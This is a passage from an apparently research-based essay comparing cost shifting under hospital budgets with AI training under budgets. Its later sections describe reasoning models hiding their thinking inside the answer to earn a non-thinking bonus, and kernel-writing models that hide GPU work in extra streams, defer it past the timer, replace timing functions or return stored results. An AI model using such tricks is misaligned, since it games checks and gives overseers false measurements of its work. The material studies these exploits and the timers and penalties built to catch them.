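Yet mortality fell for all five conditions, and hospital care improved. *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990), a paper from the same project, reports that stays became 24 percent shorter while the share of patients who died within 180 days of admission hardly changed, from 29.6 to 29.0 percent. Deaths in hospital fell much more, from 16.1 to 12.6 percent, but deaths within 30 days of admission fell by only about one percentage point. Part of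 the fall in hospital deaths was therefore probably a change in where patients died, which anyone judging the reform by hospital deaths alone would have counted as a gain in quality.

The reform probably didn't cause the real improvement either. Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation*, looked at trends over time and at subgroups of patients and hospitals, and concluded that the reform hadn't affected mortality. *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* compares hospitals whose average price rose under the new rates with hospitals whose average price fell. Where the price fell, more of the deaths happened in hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference disappeared within one or two years. It also links the reform to a rise in readmissions, whereas Draper and colleagues found no change in them.

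### Moving patients and overheads out of the budget

The fixed price didn't apply to rehabilitation hospitals or to separate rehabilitation units inside general hospitals, which Medicare still paid according to their costs, up to a limit. The number of these facilities rose from 357 in 1984 to 612 in 1987, although Gornick and Hall attribute some of the growth to late applications and a backlog of paperwork. About half of the patients in the units came from another ward of the same hospital, so a hospital could move a patient from fixed-price to cost-based payment without sending them to another hospital. Medicare anticipated such transfers and required the units to have written admission criteria, partly to discourage them.

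Newhouse and Byrne (1988) found signs of such a shift by counting all Medicare patients, in every kind of hospital. Their average stay rose between 1981 and 1984, because many more patients stayed for over 60 days, and it didn't fall below its 1981 level until 1985. Newhouse and Byrne think ordinary hospitals were passing their longest-staying patients on to exempt hospitals and units. Such transfers also affect the saving, because a day of rehabilitation cost $452, much closer to the price of an ordinary hospital day than the price of a nursing home day was.

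Hospitals could also shift costs by changing their accounts. Medicare continued to pay for outpatient care at its reported cost, and a hospital must choose how to divide shared expenses such as heating and administration among its departments. If its accountants move $100,000 of these expenses from the inpatient wards to the outpatient clinic, the fixed payments for inpatients stay the same and Medicare pays its share of the extra $100,000 in outpatient costs. The hospital's total spending has not changed.

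Eldenburg and Kallapur (1997), in *Changes in Hospital Service Mix and Cost Allocations*, found this pattern in Washington State hospitals. After 1983, the hospitals assigned more of their shared costs to outpatient departments than their earlier practice would predict. The outpatient share of their Medicare revenue also grew, and by significantly more than the outpatient share of their revenue from other patients. This comparison strengthens the evidence, because a general move towards outpatient care would have affected both groups.

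Medicare eventually extended the fixed price to some substitutes for hospital care. According to ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, Medicare's spending on post-hospital care rose from about $2.5 billion in 1986 to more than $30 billion in 1996. The 1983 reform can't explain all of that growth, because most of it came long after hospital stays had dropped. But the growth worried Congress enough that it passed a law in 1997 requiring fixed-rate payment for nursing homes too.

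### Four hours in the emergency department

In the English case, the budget limited time. In 2000, the government announced that hospital emergency departments would have to admit, discharge or transfer almost every patient within four hours of arrival. The required share was 98 percent from 2004, and the government lowered it to 95 percent in 2010. Managers could lose their jobs over long waits. By 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

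Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report that the measured share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004, even though more people were coming. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96 percent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had been. Patients may misremember their waits, but they may also include time that the hospital doesn't count.

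Inspectors reported that some hospitals started the clock later by making patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. These patients didn't get treatment any sooner, and their ambulances couldn't answer other calls, so some of the delay fell on people still waiting for an ambulance at home. Bevan and Hood cite a case in which a patient died. They don't say how many ambulances waited or for how long, so we can't compare the harm with the time that the target saved.

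Doctors surveyed by the British Medical Association also said that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. The cancellations moved the delay to surgical patients. Ambulance services had their own target, to reach life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and a third of them "corrected" their recorded times, which is tampering with the meter rather than cost shifting. Investigators could see this in the data because a suspicious number of responses were recorded as taking just under eight minutes.

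The clearest harm came from a target for outpatients. One large hospital met its limit on waits for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an undercount. The evidence came from the hospital's incident forms, which staff also filled in for patients outside the target.

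But *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) found that the four-hour target also saved lives. There were no hospitals without the target to compare with, but far more patients left the department right at four hours than just before or after. Gruber and colleagues estimated how waits would have been distributed without this spike, then compared the affected patients' treatment and survival with what the estimate implied. The comparison assumes that hospitals didn't select which patients to hurry through, and the patients' recorded characteristics gave little sign of such selection.

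They found that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 21 minutes, or 8 percent, and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 percent. Part of the cost moved to the inpatient wards. Doctors admitted more patients, since admission ended the measured wait, and many of the extra admissions seem to have been placeholders that involved little treatment. The government still paid for them, and its payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent.

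The extra admissions could have saved lives, rather than the shorter waits, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients. The target shortened waits more for some levels of severity than for others, while its effect on admissions was similar across them. When they grouped patients by how crowded the wards were, the effect on admissions varied and the effect on waits was similar. The fall in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, which suggests that the shorter waits saved lives.

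*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, where two of the three researchers work, estimates that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths within a year of a visit in 2012–13 alone. It puts the cost at £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained, about what the NHS is willing to pay for a new treatment. The shift to inpatient wards was therefore probably worth the money. The estimate doesn't show whether the ambulance queues were worth it, because it uses the waits that hospitals recorded.

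### From hospitals to trained agents

The hospitals responded much as the theory of incomplete budgets predicts. Home care was far cheaper than the hospital days it replaced, rehabilitation units were only somewhat cheaper, and a change in the accounts saved nothing. An agent that saves tokens could produce the same mixture of large, modest and nonexistent savings.

The motives are less comparable. Bevan and Hood, who draw partly on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of pay for measured work, divide managers by how they respond to targets. "Saints" report their own failures, and "honest triers" at least don't hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but exploit a target when they have reason to. "Rational maniacs" don't share those goals, and they manipulate data to conceal what they do. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed a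 target. Bevan and Hood expect honest managers to start gaming too once they see that honesty puts them at a disadvantage.

Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect on a model without anyone deciding to cheat. Unlike a manager who knows why ambulances are being kept waiting, a model can learn to shift a burden onto others without representing that they bear it.

This also makes the behaviour harder to uncover by asking. Much of the English evidence came from people describing what their own hospitals did, and four of nine hospital trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists identified the problem themselves. A developer can question a model too, but the training that shaped its behaviour also shaped its answers, which may not describe the behaviour's real cause. A model in training also has no career or reputation to protect, so the risk of exposure won't restrain it unless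 the designer builds a penalty into the reward.

Agents are much easier to experiment on, however. Draper and colleagues had no control group, because Medicare changed its payments across the whole country at once. A developer can train two copies of the same model, one with a budget and one without, and record everything each uses.

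## Do models charged for thinking or for steps spend something else instead?

Models rewarded for skipping their thinking phase can learn to think in the answer instead. Agents trained under a step budget learn to fit more API calls into each step, but the published figures don't show whether they make more calls or write more tokens overall.

### A bonus for not thinking

A reasoning model writes a long stretch of thinking between two special markers, and the text after the closing marker is its answer. Thinking helps on hard problems but wastes tokens on easy ones, so developers have tried to train hybrid models that decide for each problem whether to think.

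Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, built such a system, AutoThink, by training models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 maths problems. The basic rewards were:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Without thinking | 2 | −1 |

The training program classifies each response by where the closing marker appears. If the model writes the marker immediately, leaving the thinking phase empty, the response counts as non-thinking no matter what follows. A correct answer therefore earns one point less if the model uses the thinking phase, but there is no penalty for reasoning in the answer.

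Suppose a model solves a problem 80 percent of the time if it reasons at length and 50 percent if it doesn't. Open thinking earns 0.8 on average and a direct answer earns 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the model scores higher by thinking openly, as the designers intended. But if it writes the closing marker first and then reasons at length, it earns 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4.

With these rewards, hiding the reasoning earns more on average than thinking openly on any problem that the model can solve more than half the time. On harder problems, the penalty for a wrong non-thinking answer outweighs the bonus. Tu and colleagues found that under the basic rewards the model soon thought on every problem, so in the first of AutoThink's three training stages they reduced the reward for thinking whenever more than half of the responses in a batch used it. If three quarters of them do, a correct thinking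 response earns 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. Hiding the reasoning then earns more on average on any problem that the model can solve more than a quarter of the time.

### How much of the thinking moved

Tu and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of their method, and Gan, Liu and colleagues measured it in *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026). They tested the smaller AutoThink model on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems. After the first stage, its non-thinking responses averaged 10,845 tokens, only 9 percent fewer than the 11,976 in its thinking responses. In one non-thinking response, the model wrote the closing marker, reasoned at length with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", wrote the closing marker again and then gave the correct answer.

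These two averages come from different responses, because the model chose when to skip the thinking phase and did so in 23 percent of its attempts. Tu and colleagues forced the model to skip the phase on every problem, both before training and after all three stages, which allows a cleaner comparison. The figures below are averages over five sets of maths problems.

| | Tokens, thinking allowed | Tokens, thinking closed | Accuracy, thinking allowed | Accuracy, thinking closed |
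|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10,633 | 2,528 | 48.6% | 37.5% |
| After training | 5,408 | 4,722 | 52.1% | 50.9% |

Before training, closing the thinking phase saved 76 percent of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 11 points. After training, it saved 13 percent and lowered accuracy by about one point. With the phase closed, the trained model wrote nearly twice as much as the untrained one, so it could now do in its answer much of the work that had needed a thinking phase. The comparison is imperfect because Tu and colleagues closed the phase with different prompts, using one from earlier work for the untrained model and their own for the trained one. Some of the extra text may also be ordinary worked solutions.

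The trained model showed less sign of hidden reasoning on easier problems. On a set of 500 school competition problems, its non-thinking responses averaged 1,592 tokens, compared with 1,256 for the untrained model when it had to skip thinking. Tu and colleagues also found that words suggesting a model is talking to itself became rarer with training, especially in non-thinking responses.

Gan and colleagues found that total token use fell despite the hidden reasoning, from an average of 12,736 tokens per response in the original model to 8,140 in the first-stage model. Thinking and answer tokens cost the same to generate, and the same person pays for both, so the hidden reasoning only reduced the saving. This is a mild case of cost shifting, and its main harm is that the non-thinking label becomes meaningless.

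AutoThink's third stage also gives shorter correct responses a higher reward than longer correct responses to the same problem, in either mode. After that stage, the average non-thinking response on AIME24 had fallen to 4,537 tokens, compared with 10,655 for thinking responses. This fits the theory, since answer tokens were now metered.

### Whether the bonus was the cause

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller bonus. A correct answer earned 1 in either mode, and a response that skipped thinking by opening with the closing marker earned an extra 0.05. A model should then skip thinking if doing so lowers its chance of success by less than 5 percentage points. A model that can reason just as well in the answer loses no accuracy by skipping thinking, so it gets the bonus on every problem.

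The models Zhang and colleagues started from almost never skipped the thinking phase, so ordinary training would have had nothing to reinforce. They solved this by forcing half of the training responses to begin with the closing marker. To check whether training had moved the thinking into the answers, they searched non-thinking responses for words such as "Wait". In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with such words fell from 8.2 percent before training to 7.9 percent after. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.9 to 4.2 percent, and average length rose from 341 to 426 tokens.

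Gan and colleagues found much longer non-thinking responses when they tested the smaller AdaptThink model. On AIME24, these averaged 4,076 tokens, about 37 percent of the length of its thinking responses. The two results are compatible, because most of the responses Zhang and colleagues checked were to primary-school maths problems, which require little reasoning. Gan and colleagues excluded that set as too easy.

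They also tested a version of AdaptThink that Zhang and colleagues had trained with the bonus set to zero. Its non-thinking responses averaged 5,468 tokens on AIME24, more than with the bonus. So reasoning can move into the answer without a reward for the label. In both versions, half of the training responses had no thinking phase, and all or nearly all of their possible reward depended on a correct answer, which is enough incentive to reason in the answer instead.

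*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. It studies models trained with thinking switched off and concludes, from interventions on their weights and internal activity, that a large part of their improvement comes from thinking that leaks into the answer. Some leakage occurs even without reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that models that learned the thinking and non-thinking modes only by imitating examples still reason in the visible answer when thinking is off.

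Switching off the thinking phase amounts to a budget of zero for thinking tokens. As in the ten-check task, a cap gives the agent a reason to use an unmetered substitute as much as it needs to earn the reward, and a bonus for avoiding the metered resource gives it a reason to use the substitute more than that. The evidence for the first effect is good, but the size of the second is unknown because the AdaptThink models with and without the bonus don't differ in the expected direction.

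### Limits on the length of the answer

A natural remedy is to limit the length of non-thinking responses. According to Gan and colleagues, AdaptThink already does this, with the same limit for every problem. But Zhang and colleagues, who trained AdaptThink, report a single limit of 16,000 tokens and don't distinguish between the modes, so it's unclear how strict the limit on non-thinking responses was.

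A uniform token limit that allows honest solutions to hard problems can also allow hidden reasoning on easy ones. Suppose an honest written solution to a hard problem takes 1,000 tokens, while an easy problem takes 150 tokens to answer directly and 600 with hidden reasoning. A limit of 1,000 would allow both the honest solution and the hidden reasoning. A limit of 500 would catch the hidden reasoning, but it would also penalize the honest solution.

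Gan and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for each problem. The training program samples several responses and sets the limit at twice the average number of tokens after the closing marker in those that think openly. This works because reasoning models have already learned to write a clean solution after their thinking, so the solution's length is a fair guide to what a direct answer needs. If none of the responses thinks openly, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

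| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Without thinking, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Without thinking, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

The rewards are the same as AutoThink's except in the last row, where hiding now earns less than any other outcome. For comparison, Gan and colleagues also trained a model without that row and searched the non-thinking responses of both models for thinking words:

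| Responses with thinking words | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the limit | 3.9% | 17.9% | 94.2% |
| With the limit | 0% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

This is the clearest evidence that models learn the behaviour during training. It was rare at first and nearly universal by step 500. Both models received the bonus for skipping the thinking phase and differed only in whether long non-thinking responses lost reward, so the comparison shows what stops the behaviour but not whether the bonus causes it. The outcome probably also depends on the details of training, since Tu and colleagues used the same basic rewards and got a model that thought openly on every problem.

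The final model's rate of thinking words stayed below 10 percent on all five problem sets in the main tests. Its non-thinking responses averaged 837 tokens and its thinking responses 6,736. It used 54 percent fewer tokens overall than the original model, and accuracy rose from 37 to 41 percent. It also skipped thinking far less often than the earlier systems. On AIME24, 1.7 percent of its responses counted as non-thinking, compared with 44 percent for AdaptThink. In many of the responses that the earlier systems had labelled as non-thinking, the model probably needed to think.

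Searching for certain words is a crude test, because a model could reason without them. This matters less in Gan and colleagues' experiment, where the rewards depended on length and gave the model no reason to avoid particular words. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a riskier approach to the same leak, in which a correct non-thinking response earned less the more thinking words it contained. Near the end of training, the average response to a maths problem contained 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The report also gives rates per thousand characters, 0.21 and 0.75, which imply that responses averaged roughly 2,900 characters with the penalty and 9,700 without it. This difference in length suggests that the model probably did less reasoning, rather than only putting the same reasoning in other words.

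Another approach is to train the model thoroughly on both short and long responses before reinforcement learning begins. Gan and colleagues found the lowest rate of hidden reasoning in Thinkless, whose developers first trained it on about two million such examples, roughly 50 times as many as they used for reinforcement learning. A much larger model had to write those two million examples.

### Reasoning in comments, code and extra steps

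A coding agent has more places to put its reasoning than a model that only answers questions, including program comments, which the computer ignores, and the code of a tool call. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of how coding agents work in different languages, found a 35-line Java program that one model had submitted with 3,439 lines of comments. Another model spent two steps working out a solution in comments before it wrote any code. A budget that counted only the thinking phase would leave out all of this text, but the study doesn't connect the habit to any budget.

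Developers can also deliberately train models to reason in code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems mainly by writing and running programs. The model averaged 349 lines of code per problem, while three comparable systems averaged between 40 and 261.

*Think Anywhere in Code Generation* (2026) trained a model to pause and think while writing a program, and reports the thinking tokens used before and within the program. On a set of programming problems, the model used 283 tokens before the program and 23 within it. A model with ordinary training used 441, all before the program. So a little of the thinking moved into the program, and the total was 31 percent lower. This substitution looks harmless, but we can see that only because the study counted tokens in both places.

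Extra steps can replace thinking too, even without further training. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), researchers switched off thinking in a Qwen model working on software tasks. The median number of steps rose from 103.5 to 126 in one harness (the program around the model) and from 56 to 78.5 in another, but fell in a third. In the first two, rereading the history during the extra steps may have offset part of the saving on thinking. The results suggest that the size and even the direction of the shift depend on the harness.

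None of these four studies charged a model for thinking during training and then measured its comments, code or steps. They show that reasoning can move there, as the theory requires, but not that charging for thinking would cause it to.

### Training under a step budget

Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, with separate policies for step, call and token budgets. Each run had a budget chosen at random from six values, and the agent saw how much was left after every step.

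To choose the six values, they trained a model for task success alone and recorded what it used. For the larger model, the step budgets ranged from 10, which about 1 percent of the task-only model's runs would have met, to 29, which about 90 percent would have. They then tested the policies on 168 new tasks, with four runs per task at each budget.

Their comparison covers ten rewards that depend on the budget. Four of the main ones are below, with the score each gives to a run that stays within its budget and to one that exceeds it by 50 percent.

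| Reward | Solved, within budget | Solved, 50% over | Failed, within budget | Failed, 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.54 | 0 | −0.46 |
| Dual | 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 to −0.25 |

Sigmoid-Gate uses a smooth penalty that grows with the size of the overspend. Dual combines a penalty for the size of the overspend with a learned penalty for overspending at all, which is why its scores are ranges. None of the four rewards the agent for finishing below budget. They therefore work more like caps than like penalties on every unit used, and the theory predicts that an agent will use unmetered substitutes only as much as it needs to stay within budget.

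Training greatly improved how well the agents kept to their budgets. Before it, the larger model solved only 37 percent of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one 19 percent. Of the ten rewards, Dual came closest on average to the best result at each budget, and agents trained with Gate-Neg generally went over budget least often. The exact ranking is uncertain because most results come from a single training run per reward. When Lamb and colleagues repeated the training for one of the weaker rewards, success rates at some budgets differed between runs by about ten percentage points.

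Lamb and colleagues also report how many API calls the larger model packed into each step:

| Calls per step | Budget of 10 steps | Budget of 15 | Budget of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 1.45 | |
| Trained for task success alone | about 1 | 1.03 | about 1 |
| Trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual | about 1.9 | 1.63 to 1.76 | 1.5 to 1.6 |

In one training run, the agent had two steps left, noted that it could "batch multiple delete calls in one step", and did so. The same thing happened in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms where an agent can send several moves in one turn. With a budget of seven turns, one agent sent all the moves for a seven-move trip in a single turn and completed its task in four turns.

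The agents made more calls per step when steps were scarcer, which fits the theory. But comparing them with the task-only model exaggerates the effect, because training for task success alone reduced the number of calls per step. At a budget of 15, the budget-trained agents made about 0.7 more calls per step than the task-only model, but only 0.2 to 0.3 more than the model they all started from. Every model's prompt also advised combining calls, so the reward may not have produced this behavior by itself.

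The averages also include only runs that finished within budget. An agent that makes one call per step will rarely finish in 10 steps, so the average at that budget mostly leaves out its runs and keeps those that pack more calls into each step. This selection could explain some of the rise from 1.5 to 1.9.

### Whether total calls or tokens rose

An agent that makes more calls per step can still make fewer calls in total. Ten steps at 1.9 calls each make 19 calls, while 32 steps at 1.5 make 48. The task-only model's median run took 22 steps and 22 calls, so at the tightest budget, 10 steps, the trained agents probably made fewer calls than the task-only model usually did. At a budget of 15, they could have made up to about 26, so their total may have been higher or lower. The totals are also hard to compare because the tasks that an agent finishes in 10 steps are probably easier than average.

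Packing several calls into one turn is likely to be harmless substitution if the total number of calls stays the same or falls. But it carries a risk, because the agent commits to later calls before seeing the results of earlier ones. In BabyAI, one unrecognised move cancels the whole block and still uses up the turn. In AppWorld, a mistaken loop could delete the wrong playlists before the agent noticed. Such damage lowers the reward only if it makes the task fail.

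Thinking is the more worrying substitute. The step and call budgets left it unmetered up to an allowance of 768 tokens for the larger model and 512 for the smaller one. An agent with fewer steps has good reason to plan each one more carefully, and training would reward this if it made the agent succeed more often.

The allowance seems to have left plenty of room for extra thinking. When the prompt stated a token budget, the larger task-only model used about 2,400 tokens in its median run. Spread over 22 steps, this is about 110 tokens a step for reasoning and code together. If the allowance applies to each step, as seems likely, an agent with 10 steps could use up to 7,680 tokens on thinking alone, about three times the task-only model's total in less than half as many steps.

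We don't know whether anything like this happened, because Lamb and colleagues don't report token use under step budgets. Except for the number of calls per step, they report the use of each resource only for policies whose budget counted it. A rise in thinking would have been easy to miss, since a policy that thought three times as long would have had the same recorded budget use.

Under call budgets, by contrast, the number of calls depended strongly on task difficulty but little on budget size. Since combining calls doesn't save any, an agent can use fewer only by avoiding repeats or doing without the information. The weak effect of budget size is what the theory predicts for a resource with few substitutes, although the agents might still have replaced some documentation lookups with unmetered thinking or guesses.

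### Penalties for each tool call

Developers of search agents often penalise tool calls directly, because a model trained only for accuracy tends to search more than it needs to. *LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest calls the model has used to answer a question well. If a later run uses more, part of its reward shrinks exponentially with the excess. If two searches were once enough, a third is penalised even if it is short, but long queries and pages of results in the first two add no penalty.

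An agent can reduce such a penalty in three ways. It can skip useless searches, as intended, ask for more in each search, or replace searches with reasoning or with facts it remembers, correctly or not. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may lead a model to avoid tools altogether before it has learned when they help. Neither paper's published account of its penalty shows whether fewer calls led to longer queries or more reasoning, because a count of calls can't distinguish these responses.

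A rise in reasoning wouldn't prove that a penalty had caused it, either. *PRIOR* (2026) measured how much models reason before each tool call. In the models' initial training examples, reasoning before each call averaged 623 tokens in examples with few calls and 161 in those with many. Reinforcement learning then increased the reasoning before the first call from 306 to 391 tokens in one model and from 266 to 385 in another. *PRIOR* attributes this growth to accuracy, since models that reasoned more before a call were more likely to reach the right answer. An agent penalized for calls might reason more for the same reason, so only a comparison with an agent trained without the penalty could show how much of the growth was cost shifting.

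## Do programs optimized for speed hide work from the clock?

Models rewarded for writing fast GPU programs have learned to put work where the timer doesn't measure it. In most of the reported cases, the same machine still did the same work, so the models hid the work without shifting it to anyone else.

A GPU is a chip that does many calculations at once, and most AI models run on them. A *kernel* is a program that runs on a GPU. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to run, so several groups have trained language models to write them, often using KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program, and the model has to write code that gives the same output in less time. The reward rises with the measured speedup:

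$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

Running time is the metered resource. Every millisecond saved raises the reward, so the reward in effect penalizes each unit of running time rather than capping the total.

### How a timer misses work

The main program gives the GPU work by putting jobs in a queue, called a *stream*, and carries on while the GPU runs them. Jobs in one stream run in order, but jobs in different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench's timer put a start marker and an end marker in the main stream, and the GPU recorded when it reached each one.

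Suppose a calculation takes 2 milliseconds. In the main stream, the GPU reaches the end marker only after finishing the calculation, so the timer reads 2 milliseconds. If the program puts the calculation in a second stream, the GPU reaches the end marker almost immediately and the timer might read 0.1, an apparent 20-fold speedup. KernelBench recorded the end time, then waited for all streams to finish before it checked the output, so the answer was ready and correct by the time of the check.

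Extra streams also have legitimate uses. If a calculation has two independent halves that take 1 millisecond each, and the GPU has room for both, running them in separate streams halves the time.

### Hidden streams in CUDA-L1

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used reinforcement learning to train a model on KernelBench. In their first implementation, 82 of the model's 250 programs (32.8 percent) used extra streams to appear faster than they were. This led to an overall 18-fold speedup, which Li and colleagues call entirely artificial.

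Their measurements were otherwise careful. In the procedure they describe, each program has a GPU to itself and runs for 30 minutes, in random order with the reference. They discard results that vary too much and repeat suspiciously large speedups on a second GPU. These precautions reduce noise, but they can't reveal work on a hidden stream, because the timer misses it every time.

Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt wasn't enough to solve the problem, so they changed the timer instead. Its end marker now waits for every stream the program has created, and programs still get credit for using streams honestly. After this and other repairs, the system's average speedup was 3.12 and its median was 1.42.

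The exploit could have spread through training, which makes high-scoring programs more likely, or through the prompts, which each include two earlier programs and their scores, favoring high scorers. Once a program with a hidden stream had scored well, the model could have copied it from the prompt without any change to its weights. The count of 82 doesn't distinguish between these two routes, but in both cases the exploit spread because it improved the score.

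This is a weak case of cost shifting. Time in the main stream fell and time in another stream rose, but the total stayed about the same, and the same GPU owner bore both. The main effect was a false time measurement, as in meter tampering. It would harm anyone who relied on it, such as someone who replaced a working program with one that was no faster.

### Work that starts after the clock stops

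Users of the project found another exploit, in which the program returns a placeholder instead of a result. The placeholder stores the inputs and does the calculation only when something reads the answer. In the test, the correctness check reads it first, after the timer has stopped.

This is closer to real cost shifting, because in a working application the next program to use the result would have to wait for the calculation. Li and colleagues' fix requires the output to be an ordinary array of numbers, already stored in memory, before the clock stops.

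Other programs skipped work altogether. Some shrank the problem, and some stored an earlier answer and returned it when a new input arrived at the same memory address. This is reward hacking but not cost shifting, because nothing else does the skipped work.

Li and colleagues added a second model that inspects the code whenever the reward jumps, to catch exploits they hadn't yet thought of. They also limited how much one very high score could influence training. This limit keeps a false 1,000-fold speedup from counting more than a much smaller one, but the false speedup still counts at least as much as an honest improvement.

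### The same exploits in later agents

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia, had agents speed up 235 programs over several rounds. Each round's agents could build on valid solutions from earlier rounds. The exploits in this case came from existing models searching for speed, with no further training on the reward. Automated checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent. The four most common exploits were:

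| Exploit | Share of all submissions | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers | 6.4% | The GPU does it less accurately |
| Replacing the timing functions | 3.3% | The GPU may do all of it, but the recorded time is false |
| Using a hidden stream | 2.5% | The GPU does it outside the timed stream |
| Returning a stored result | 1.6% | The GPU skips it |

Hidden streams therefore made up about a sixth of the flagged submissions. Their share can't be compared directly with the 32.8 percent in CUDA-L1, because that figure describes programs from a model trained on the faulty timer, while this one covers everything the agents submitted, including their failures.

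One submission used a feature that records GPU jobs and then replays them. The recording pass did the calculation and filled in the correct output, but the submission sent its jobs to a stream that the feature wasn't recording, so each timed replay was empty and took almost no time. A human programmer could easily make this mistake, and a search for the fastest program would keep it whether or not anyone intended to cheat.

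Similar problems appeared later in 2026. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that agents sometimes achieved apparent speedups of more than 1,000-fold, and that a program could pass the correctness checks by returning stored outputs. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, lists hiding work outside the measured period among the exploits it must guard against.

### Better timers and their costs

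To catch hidden work, Lin, Modi and colleagues count the program's active threads and make the GPU finish the jobs in every stream. They also check that the timing functions are still the original ones, and have a language model read each submission before running it. They ban extra streams, which rules out some legitimate programs, but they expect the loss to be small for the heavy calculations in language models.

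They also calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly do each task:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

For one task, the shortest physically possible run time is 0.06 milliseconds. A measured time below the minimum leads to an audit, but this check catches only extreme cases. A program that takes 1 millisecond and hides 0.9 milliseconds of it would appear to take 0.1 milliseconds, which is still physically possible.

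A timer outside the program leaves fewer places to hide work. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) installs each new kernel in a real AI system, and a separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response. If a kernel moves work to another stream, thread or process, that work either delays the response, so the timer counts it, or isn't finished in time, so the output is wrong. Huang and colleagues argue this from the design and don't test it against actual exploits. The timer also measures only time, so a kernel that used twice as much memory would score the same if it produced the same response as quickly.

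*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for weaknesses in scoring programs. One model attacks the scoring program, another repairs it, and a third step checks that an honest solution still passes. On KernelBench, the success rate of known exploits fell from 62 percent to zero. The attackers were told to cheat, so these rates measure how weak the scoring program was, not how often models cheat unprompted.

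One attacking agent achieved an apparent speedup of 93,862x by making the reference program do useless extra calculations. Because the score is a ratio, slowing the reference program raises it just as speeding up the new program does. Unlike a hidden stream, this trick increases the total amount of computation.

Telling agents not to cheat is a weaker defence than fixing the timer. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* puts rules against cheating in every agent's first prompt. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives its agents similar guidance but relies on code inspection and isolation to enforce it, which fits what Li and colleagues found.

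### When only cheating earns a reward

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, describe a case where training is especially likely to reinforce cheating. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one earned nothing. They first tried small models, including one with 7 billion parameters that rarely wrote a correct kernel. It often copied the reference program instead, which gave the right output without any new kernel, and it failed to learn the task.

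Baronio and colleagues explain this by the way training compares attempts. The program samples 16 attempts at a task and converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces that attempt:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

A copy of the reference runs at the reference's speed, so it earns 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. If the other 15 attempts fail, the copy's advantage is nearly 4. If eight honest kernels also earn 1.3, the copy's advantage falls to about 0.9, and the honest kernels are reinforced equally. If the honest kernels are faster than the reference, the copy's advantage is lower still.

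A very tight budget can create the same situation for a capable model. If each run has a 1 percent chance of succeeding within its budget without using unmetered resources, roughly the rate at Lamb and colleagues' limit of 10 steps, about 92 percent of groups of eight runs contain no such success. A run that meets the limit by using an unmetered resource would then usually be the only one in its group to be rewarded. Mixing in looser budgets, as Lamb and colleagues did, gives runs more chances to succeed without unmetered resources.

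Baronio and colleagues switched to a 32-billion-parameter model and gave no reward to programs that called the reference library's functions. Before this check, the larger model had also cheated, by rewriting only the easy parts of a task and leaving the slow part unchanged. Models can therefore cheat even when honest solutions are within reach. In CUDA-L1, the final system found real speedups on 226 of the 250 tasks, so honest improvements were usually possible, but using a hidden stream could earn a much higher reward.

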